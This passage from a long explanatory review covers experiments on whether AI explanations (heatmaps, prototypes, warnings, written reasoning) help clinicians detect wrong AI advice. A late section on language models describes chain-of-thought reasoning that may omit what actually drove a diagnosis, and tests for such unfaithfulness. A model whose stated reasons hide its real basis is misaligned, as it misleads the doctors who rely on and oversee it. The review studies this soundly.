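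Many experiments can't detect whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so the improvement in its title is not evidence that explanations help people catch errors. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Only 13 analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

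### Wrong advice without an explanation

AI advice without explanations can help on average. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

The result is quite different when researchers look only at wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. Averaging over all the mammograms would have hidden much of this fall. Sánchez treats it as a warning, not as proof of harm in practice, because the reading session was simulated.

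Reverberi and colleagues (2022) found that endoscopists judging bowel polyps with an AI system followed its advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe the same tendency in two of the studies they reviewed. Doctors can evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent without an explanation, using their own reading of the case. An explanation helps them catch errors only if it makes them better at this.

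### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used deliberately biased models to test whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. The 457 clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph, and assessed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as possible causes. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, they assessed two patients without AI, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. Some clinicians saw only the predictions, while others also saw heatmaps.

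Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living gives the changes from this baseline.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The loss caused by the biased models was about two percentage points smaller with heatmaps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the heatmaps did help, they made up for only a fifth of the loss.

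The heatmaps showed the model's bias, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the result. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* mentions heatmaps that highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of a shortcut, but they would have had to recognise it as a reason to discard the prediction. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found something similar in the dog-breed experiment described earlier, where people who had not been warned about shortcuts overlooked them.

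Averaging these results can also mislead. Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard one for 90% of patients and like the biased one for 10%. Compared with working alone, clinicians would gain about 1.5 points from plain predictions and 3.1 from predictions with heatmaps. Heatmaps roughly double the average gain, but about 1.4 of the extra 1.6 points come from patients for whom the model worked normally.

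A smaller experiment found even less protection against wrong advice. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of children's faces, chosen so that an AI model was wrong on a third of them. For each photograph, the geneticists chose one of five syndromes or "unaffected", first unaided and again after seeing the model's probabilities. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had influenced the model.

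An answer scored +1 if it changed from wrong to right, −1 if it changed from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. The geneticists also rated their confidence on a five-point scale each time.

| Average change after seeing the advice | Advice only (18 people) | Advice with explanation (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, model right | +0.190 | +0.146 |
| Answers, model wrong | −0.213 | −0.205 |
| Confidence, model right | +0.296 | +0.409 |
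| Confidence, model wrong | −0.056 | −0.154 |

When the model was wrong, a net of about one in five answers switched from right to wrong, whether or not the geneticists saw an explanation. But confidence fell somewhat more in the group that saw explanations, so some geneticists may have suspected an error without changing their answer back. This could still be useful in a clinic, because an uncertain doctor is more likely to order a test. The experiment didn't let participants order tests, and with 13 people the difference in confidence may be due to chance.

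### Why heatmaps helped some radiologists

Senoner and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result, and Hatherley and colleagues rely on it in their defence of post hoc explanations. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest radiographs were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the AI's advice alone. With heatmaps, they were more likely to follow the advice when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the gain did not come only from greater trust. The paper also reports a benefit for factory inspectors checking electronic products for defects.

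The difference between the tasks may explain why heatmaps helped here but hardly at all in the experiment with biased models. A lung lesion or a damaged component is in a particular place, so if the heatmap highlights a spot where the expert sees nothing, the advice is probably wrong. The cause of respiratory failure is harder to localise, and heat over the lungs is compatible with both pneumonia and heart failure. The tumour dispute is more like the respiratory failure task, because the doctor and the model agree on where the tumour is.

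Kraft and colleagues also report a benefit, in a task where experts can check each marked event. Eight sleep specialists looked for arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. The study's "transparent" AI displayed its confidence, its decision threshold and the recording channels that contributed most. When the specialists used it to review their own finished scoring, their median performance in identifying individual arousals was about 30% better than with an AI that gave only its answers. They took longer, but seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes.

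The experiment can't show which part of the display helped, because specialists saw the confidence values and highlighted channels together. The AI had also learned from the same clinical standard that the researchers used to show that it outperformed unaided experts, so a specialist could improve by that standard simply by copying the AI.

An experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), which Kraft and colleagues summarise, compared two kinds of explanation for chest radiographs. Local explanations pointed out features in the patient's own radiograph, and global ones compared it with prototypes. Radiologists were more accurate with local explanations and more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without noticing the influence. Radiologists who don't notice that an explanation has swayed them are unlikely to correct for it when the advice is wrong.

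### More confidence without more accuracy

In other experiments, the advice improved the clinicians' decisions and the explanation added little. In the experiment closest to the tumour example, Weina Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a group of brain tumours, on 25 MRI scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that the surgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation.

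If every surgeon graded every scan, the last step amounts to about 7 more correct answers out of 875. The surgeons may have caught 7 more errors, or they may have accepted 20 more right predictions and 13 more wrong ones. Either would produce the same three averages.

Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in melanoma diagnosis. Explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, but did not make them more accurate than the AI's advice alone did. A doctor who is more confident but no more accurate may be less inclined to ask for a second opinion, so such explanations could make errors harder to catch later.

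### Ten clinicians, ten reactions

All these results are averages over clinicians, who can react to the same explanation in opposite ways. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) recruited nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each judged 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate plus an explanation.

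The model was adapted from the prototype network described earlier. It divided pregnancies of 13 to 42 weeks into 13 age ranges, most about two weeks wide, and chose one for each image. The researchers simplified the network so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its calculation on average, so the clinicians could see most of what determined the estimate.

| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
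| Unaided | 23.5 days |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 days |
| With estimate and explanation | 14.3 days |

The estimate clearly helped, but the further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. That gain could also be due to practice, because every clinician saw the explanations in the third and last stage.

Individual results varied widely around the small average gain. Two clinicians reduced their error by 7.1 days after the explanations were added, and two others increased theirs by more than four days. One of the latter two wrote that the explanations had made them lose interest in the model's opinion, so they stopped looking at its predictions. The other had found it interesting to see how the AI reached its estimate. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two clinicians agreed with the model on every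 image in both stages.

Nicolson and colleagues found that age, clinical experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict which sonographers would benefit from the explanations, so a hospital could not have known in advance whom to give them to. Only the sonographers' answers afterwards were related to the change, as those who said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved. This correlation is fragile because the study had only ten participants, and the paper cites earlier work on prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation were unrelated to how much it influenced them.

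Pregnancy age is a number, so a clinician can follow the model part of the way. Nicolson and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a clinician first estimates 30 weeks, the model estimates 26 and the clinician settles on 28, the weight is 0.5. The weight averaged 0.65 when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, which again is not a clear difference.

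They also needed a definition of over-reliance that doesn't require calling an estimate right or wrong, so they compared the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. In the example above, if the true age is 25 weeks, the model is closer than the clinician was, and moving towards the model's estimate is appropriate. If the true age is 31 weeks, the clinician was closer, and the same move is over-reliance. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

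The model's average error on its own was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it than they did with its help. They normally estimate gestational age by measuring the fetal head, so doing it by eye was unfamiliar to all of them. A clinician who always moved their estimate towards the model's would have scored well on the new measure without checking any prototypes. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether explanations persuade clinicians to use a model more accurate than they are than on whether explanations help an expert catch the model's mistakes.

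The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust in the model did not. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice than at the start. One clinician complained that the matched images were often unrelated to the one on the screen, which is the weakness of prototypes discussed earlier.

### When the explanation is wrong

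An explanation can also do harm when the advice is sound. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and then with the dose and a list of the factors behind it. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses.

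The average error fell from 1.14 units of insulin to 1.01 with the recommendation, and to 0.89 with both the recommendation and the explanation. The drop from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. Confidence rose much more clearly, from 7.18 to 7.79 and then 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They randomly shuffled the factors and their contributions, so the wrong factors seemed to have raised or lowered the dose. The recommendation stayed the same, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. The benefit shrank or turned into harm, especially for the junior clinicians. The clinicians evidently read the explanations, and faulty ones could make their decisions worse. However, the researchers scored benefit by combining dose accuracy with confidence, so part of the harm may be lost confidence,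 which is a sensible reaction to an explanation that makes no medical sense.

Doctors reviewed early versions of the genuine explanations in this study, and He and colleagues added medical rules to the calculation, for example to discourage explanations in which falling blood sugar raised the insulin dose. This increased the overlap between the system's ten most important factors and those chosen by experts from 58.6% to 80.6%. It made the explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the model. If the model did raise the dose when blood sugar fell, the rules would tend to hide that error and make it harder for a clinician to catch.

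Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to how well an explanation protects them from AI errors. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians and medical students about chest radiographs. They tested eight kinds of explanation, each with one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, and participants rated them harder to understand than no explanation. Participants most liked a box around the abnormality together with a written report, but even with this, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Since each method came with only two diagnoses, one difficult radiograph could have changed the ranking.

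### Why the results differ

A review by Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. This count gives small and large experiments equal weight, and it doesn't show what happened when the AI was wrong. The review also found three studies in which explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, and two others in which clinicians appropriately trusted the AI less after it had explained wrong advice.

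Some of the variation may come from the type of explanation. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several, explanations that showed similar cases or named findings were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Heatmaps and related methods more often improved opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear.

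The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the studies also differed in task, model and participants. Two experiments let clinicians use these supposedly better explanations. Nicolson and colleagues found no clear gain from prototypes, and the dermatologists in the slider experiment described earlier were no more accurate when they corrected named findings. Jackson and colleagues mention two studies that directly compared different explanations of individual predictions, and neither found a difference in performance.

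Expertise also matters, but its effect varies between studies. Of the 17 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues that compared how much AI advice improved the performance of experts and non-experts, nine found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts and two found larger gains for experts. In two studies, experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. There is less evidence on how expertise changes the effect of explanations. Nicolson and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations of X-ray advice helped clinicians who were not specialists in the task but not those who were. In another study, when the AI's advice was uncertain, explanations helped experts but not non-experts.

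These findings are compatible if less experienced clinicians are more easily persuaded. In the insulin study, the junior clinicians gained most from good explanations and lost most from faulty ones. Specialists change their minds less often, so explanations have less chance to help or harm them. In the tumour dispute, an explanation that improves trainees' average accuracy may therefore not help the pathologist who has already decided on type 3.

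The share of wrong advice in an experiment also affects its result. Researchers choose this share, which ranges from none in the strep throat study to half in the survey by Wagner and Schlippe. In the experiment on facial photographs, plain advice improved answers by 0.190 when the model was right and worsened them by 0.213 when it was wrong. With a third of the advice wrong, the average change was +0.056. If these two rates stayed the same, the average would have been about +0.15 with a tenth of the advice wrong, and slightly negative with half. The same model, doctors and display could therefore appear helpful or harmful in a review, depending on the share of wrong advice.

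In practice, the rates would probably change. A clinician who sees an obvious mistake in every second case becomes suspicious and starts to check, while one who has seen 50 correct predictions in a row may not examine the next one closely. Experiments with many errors may therefore overstate how often doctors would catch rare errors in daily work.

Finally, many of the experiments are too small to show whether explanations help. Suppose clinicians reject 40% of wrong advice without an explanation and 50% with one, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, an experiment needs about 385 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each clinician judges 20 cases and the model is wrong in four of them, each group needs roughly 96 clinicians. In practice it needs more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

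In the facial photograph study, the group with explanations made at most 78 such decisions. The studies by Kraft and colleagues and by He and colleagues each had eight participants, and Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias. In experiments this small, "no significant effect" is compatible with both a useful benefit and serious harm. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues was much larger, with 457 clinicians who each saw three biased predictions. That gives nearly 700 readings per group if the groups were about equal, which is enough to make a large protective effect of those heatmaps unlikely, but not enough to tell whether the two-point difference was real.

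## The effort of checking and other ways to prompt it

A heatmap that marks a suspected lung lesion can help because the radiologist can look at the marked spot and judge it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the model's answer, and that it helps more the more it reduces the effort of checking. For a single decision, they consider this more important than whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

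They measure success by whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. They list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In 21 of these, they found that the explanation did not allow verification, and no team achieved complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and every team achieved it. In the other three, the team also did better than either partner alone, but it did so even when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence.

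This split is suspiciously clean because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. The list therefore shows that their theory fits past studies, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. None of the five favourable cases is medical; they cover trivia, other question answering and mazes. The only clinical task on the list, treating sepsis, is among the 21.

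### What a person can verify

If an AI claims that a maze has a way out but doesn't explain why, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws its path, the person only has to trace the line and look for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The check can confirm the AI's claim but can't refute it, because the maze may have a way out even if the AI's path goes through a wall.

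A passage from a trusted source can work in a similar way. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer at a glance. A cited guideline could likewise let a pathologist confirm within a minute that type 1 tumours must have a certain mutation. This would settle a dispute about the definition of type 1, but not one about what is on the slide or whether this patient's tumour has the mutation.

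A heatmap usually allows much less checking. Fok and Weld compare the Einstein example with a film review that opens with praise and ends by calling the film terrible. The AI rates the review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it. If it highlights the praise, that may be a sensible reason for the rating, but the rating is still wrong. In the tumour dispute, a heatmap that highlights the tumour is compatible with both diagnoses. One that highlights an artefact gives the doctor a reason for doubt, but the model may still be right for the wrong reason, and the doctor still has to diagnose the tumour from scratch.

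How much verification helps also depends on how well the person can solve the case alone after rejecting an answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people, one who is right 80% of the time alone and one who is right 50% of the time. Both get help from an AI that is right 10% of the time, and they can check its answers perfectly. If they accept its right answers and solve the other cases themselves, they reach 82% and 55%.

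Diagnosis also involves comparing alternatives. In another of their examples, people have to find the closest of a maze's three exits. A path to one exit shows that it can be reached, but not that it is the closest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit, though they didn't test this. The tumour dispute is more like this second maze, because good evidence for type 1 doesn't show that the evidence for type 3 is worse.

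### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe a choice between relying on the AI and engaging with the task, by solving it or verifying the AI's answer. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging against the benefit of a correct answer. This would explain why explanations made no difference in many earlier studies. In one of those studies, checking the AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient of a meal took about as much effort as estimating the whole meal.

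Five experiments tested the idea with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI was right in 80% of cases, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the path it showed went through a wall.

| Change | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Adding a highlighted path, easy or medium maze | No clear change |
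| Adding a highlighted path, hard maze | Lower |
| Replacing the highlighted path with written directions, medium or hard maze | Higher |
| Raising the bonus per correct hard maze from $0.01 to $0.50 | Lower |

The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, so the results only partly confirmed their predictions. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information as the highlighted path, but helped no more than giving no explanation. In an exploratory test, the part of the path beyond the wall was blue, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They valued explanations more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and valued highlighted paths more than written directions.

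If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, a perfect check earns an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower. At the experiments' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants would earn those amounts in 30 seconds and in less than one second. By the same reasoning, checking becomes less rewarding as a model improves. A doctor has to check about 100 answers to find one error if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but about five if it is wrong 20% of the time.

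Far more than 50 cents is at stake in a tumour diagnosis, which should encourage checking. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to high-stakes work or to professionals. Their explanations were also unusually good, because anyone who traced the path would find the error. A heatmap for a wrong diagnosis often shows no such mistake.

Accepting advice without checking can also be sensible, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an unsure person who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Under the usual definition, the person over-relies on the AI whenever they follow one of its rare errors. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knows beforehand. A doctor would find it difficult to estimate which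 is more likely to be right about a particular patient, since a model that is better overall may be worse at recognising type 3.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

In many early studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was far more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) lists several, including one on detecting fake reviews in which people alone were right in 51.1% of cases, the AI alone in 87.0%, and people with the AI's help in 74.6%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow its advice more often also improves their accuracy.

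Bansal and colleagues therefore used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, compared with 85% to 87% for people working alone, and on 65% of the law school questions, compared with 67%. In the review tasks, each version of the experiment had about 100 online participants. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw highlighted words or, for the law school questions, a short written argument.

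People working with the AI performed better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even when a human had written the explanation.

Later research gives little reason to expect explanations to help in general. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, because an average over many studies could hide the benefit of a few explanations that make checking easy.

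### Sources beside the answer

In fact-checking, people can verify the AI's answer more directly by comparing it with its sources. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave 208 online participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, eight claims that an AI had judged true or false. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty about it.

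| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, so the explanations did not clearly increase over-reliance here. But people who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents, apparently because some treated the explanation as a summary. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the sources less.

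Participants may have checked more because the documents were easy to access. In earlier studies, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources, whereas 64% of the participants here opened both documents for every claim. But the studies also differed in other ways.

Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than anything else, and Warren and colleagues conclude that evidence is a key part of how people judge an AI's output. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many errors the documents prevented. Even with them, participants used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Participants could also choose "more research" without having to do any, while a doctor who orders another test has to justify the cost and delay.

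In the tumour dispute, the main source is the slide, which the pathologist has already examined, so a link to it adds little unless the model points out something the pathologist missed. A molecular result or an earlier scan would provide new evidence.

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied expert call screeners in child welfare who encountered erroneous risk scores in real use. Vicente and Matute cite this work when they describe people who use helpful advice and discard wrong recommendations. A screener can check a score against what the caller reported without needing an explanation from the model.

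### Making people think before they accept

If people accept advice because that is the easiest option, designers can make accepting it harder. Cognitive forcing does this by, for example, making people wait for the AI's explanation or give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs in a task about photographs of food. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing reduced acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

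In the earlier example of 100 cases, the doctors caught 12 of the model's errors, rejected 8 of its right answers and got at most 84 cases right. Suppose forcing leads them to catch 15 errors but reject 12 right answers. Although they catch more errors, they now get at most 83 cases right (68 right answers accepted plus 15 errors caught).

In the framework of Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing increases the effort of relying on the AI, while a good explanation reduces the effort of checking it. Forcing gives the doctor no new evidence about whether "type 1" is right. Fok and Weld add that it takes time and effort and makes people less satisfied. They suggest that forcing may work better with an explanation people can verify, since they then have something useful to do with the extra thought.

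### Evidence for each diagnosis, without a verdict

A program can also leave out the recommendation. Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI, in which the program presents evidence for and against each possible answer and the person decides. For the disputed tumour, it might list round nuclei as evidence for type 1 and dead tissue as evidence for type 3. This is like the maze with a path drawn to each exit. Fok and Weld suggest this approach may keep people from fixating on the first answer they see.

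Bansal and colleagues tested something similar in a pilot study with beer reviews. One version highlighted only the words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted words that supported the opposite. The two-sided version led to less over-reliance when the AI was wrong, but the one-sided version did better overall. Both versions still showed the AI's answer, so the pilot was not a full test of Miller's proposal.

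The researchers then tried showing the opposing evidence only when the AI's confidence was below its median. For the reviews in the main experiment, this rule picked out seven of the AI's eight errors, along with 18 of its 42 right answers. The rule targeted errors well, but explanations still did no better than the plain confidence score.

Two-sided evidence takes longer to read, and a doctor who is less accurate than the model may do worse without seeing its verdict. The evidence for type 3 also comes from the same program, so if the program failed to detect the dead tissue, the list will omit this finding and the case for type 3 will look weaker than it is.

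### Warnings about errors

Displaying a warning that the AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. Vicente and Matute tested such a warning in three experiments with students and online participants, who classified tissue samples for a made-up disease by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on the same kind of sample. The table shows how often participants misclassified these samples.

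| Experiment | Message about the AI | Participants' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% |
| 1 | None | 29% |
| 2 | General warning about errors and bias | 17% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% |
| 3 | General warning about errors and bias | 32% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | Warning, but no advice from the AI | 4% |

The general warning had a clear effect in the second experiment but not in the third, which repeated the same message. In the first experiment, the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that developers should state error rates instead of accuracy. The last row is more troubling than the warnings' small effect, because people got about a third of these samples wrong with the AI's advice, even after a warning, although they could do the task almost perfectly alone.

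The warnings did not lead participants in the first experiment to make more errors when the AI was right, and they may have had a lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the same kind of sample, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. A trainee who works with a flawed model might similarly learn its mistakes, although these participants were not doctors.

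A user can know how often an AI errs without knowing when. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but they followed its wrong advice most often. A more specific warning might help more. Fok and Weld describe a user who knows that an AI rarely gives false positives and so checks only its negative answers. In the tumour dispute, "this model often mistakes type 3 for type 1" would be much more useful than "this model is wrong in 20% of cases".

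### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, propose that researchers stop trying to win users' trust with post hoc explanations of black-box models and concentrate on verification, in which qualified experts follow agreed protocols to test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The experts don't need to make claims about how the model works internally. The proposal does not reject models that people can understand directly, or the use of explanations to find a model's faults.

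Much of this fits the experiments. In the brain tumour series described earlier, re-examination and further molecular tests resolved most of the disputes without anyone needing to know how the classifier's 10,000 trees had voted. When such a test is available in time, it distinguishes type 1 from type 3 better than a heatmap does.

But an explanation can be the easiest way to find out whether a system's answer for a particular patient is wrong, which testing it on many patients doesn't settle. The drawn path in the maze, the quoted sentence about Einstein and the marked lung lesion all let people check an individual answer. A named finding lets them check it only in part. The pathologist can check whether the nuclei are round, but may still need other evidence on how strongly round nuclei point to type 1.

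Afroogh and colleagues also repeat the objection that post hoc explanations may be unfaithful, but faithfulness matters less for a single answer. The path through the maze would still show the way out if another program had drawn it. Fok and Weld accept that faithfulness can matter for finding faults in a model, such as reliance on a shortcut.

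## Language models: written reasoning and replies to an expert's objection

A language model can explain a diagnosis of "type 1" in writing and name findings that the doctor can look for on the slide. Unlike a heatmap, it can also reply when the doctor objects. But the explanation may leave out what led to the diagnosis, and whether the model changes its answer after an objection may have little to do with who is right.

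### How a model writes its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the program selects one. Multimodal models do the same but also take images as input. The model generates both the diagnosis and the reasons for it this way, so whichever comes first can affect the other.

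Let x be the case, y the diagnosis and r the written reasons. If the model names a diagnosis and then explains it, the probability of the whole reply is

P(y, r | x) = P(y | x) × P(r | x, y)

The reasons don't appear in the first factor, so they can't have influenced the diagnosis. They are text that fits a diagnosis the model has already given. If the model writes its reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought, the probability is

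P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

Now the reasoning can influence the diagnosis. But the second factor still contains x, so something in the case can affect the diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning. For example, if the referral letter mentions a suspected type 1 tumour, the model may write about round nuclei and then answer "type 1" mainly because of the letter.

A model can also write reasons for a diagnosis it never made. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) had a language model explain how patients' complaints fitted particular diagnoses, some of which came from the patients' doctors. The model's explanations of the doctors' diagnoses could not be accounts of how anyone had reached them. Between 5% and 30% of its outputs contained potential errors, yet the three doctors who read the explanations agreed with the diagnoses significantly more often.

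Many recent models write a chain of thought before every answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text gives the model room for intermediate computation and tends to make its answers more accurate. Users often don't see the text, and may instead get a summary by a smaller model or just a label such as "analysing". A doctor who reads such a summary is two steps away from whatever determined the diagnosis.

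### Testing whether the reasons are faithful

One test adds a cue to the case, such as a note that a colleague suspects type 1, and compares the replies with and without it. If the cue changes the diagnosis but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete. Another test cuts the reasoning short or inserts a wrong step, and lets the model finish. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the missing or wrong steps. A third test removes a finding that the reasoning cites. If the model wrote "type 1 because of the round nuclei", it should be less likely to diagnose type 1 when the description omits them.

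These tests can expose unfaithful reasoning but can't prove that reasoning is faithful, because a text that mentions one cue may omit another. Lack and colleagues report that studies have found that chains of thought do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

Some medical experiments have done the first half of the cue test, changing the input and watching the prediction. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) examined how OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a small multimodal model, judged whether skin lesions were malignant. The researchers suspected that blue and purple skin markings influenced the model's judgments, so they added such dots to generated images of plain skin. The dots affected the model's output on darker skin whether or not the prompt included example cases, but on lighter skin only when it included none. The experiment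 identified a cause without relying on anything the model wrote, but the researchers didn't check whether written reasons would have mentioned the dots.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. That seems too strong if the doctor treats the reasons as claims to check, not as an account of how the model works. The doctor can check "There is no dead tissue" against the slide, whatever role it played in the model's computation. Like the path drawn through the maze, such a claim can help the doctor even if it isn't faithful.

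The model's claims about the image may be the most important ones to check. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists traced most of the models' failures to missed or misread visual features rather than to faulty reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore be logical but start from a finding that isn't there. The pathologist should compare the stated findings with the slide before following the argument.

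### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning helps doctors. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a brief answer, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that ended in one diagnosis.

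| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy, compared with no AI | Followed GPT-4 when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | +5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

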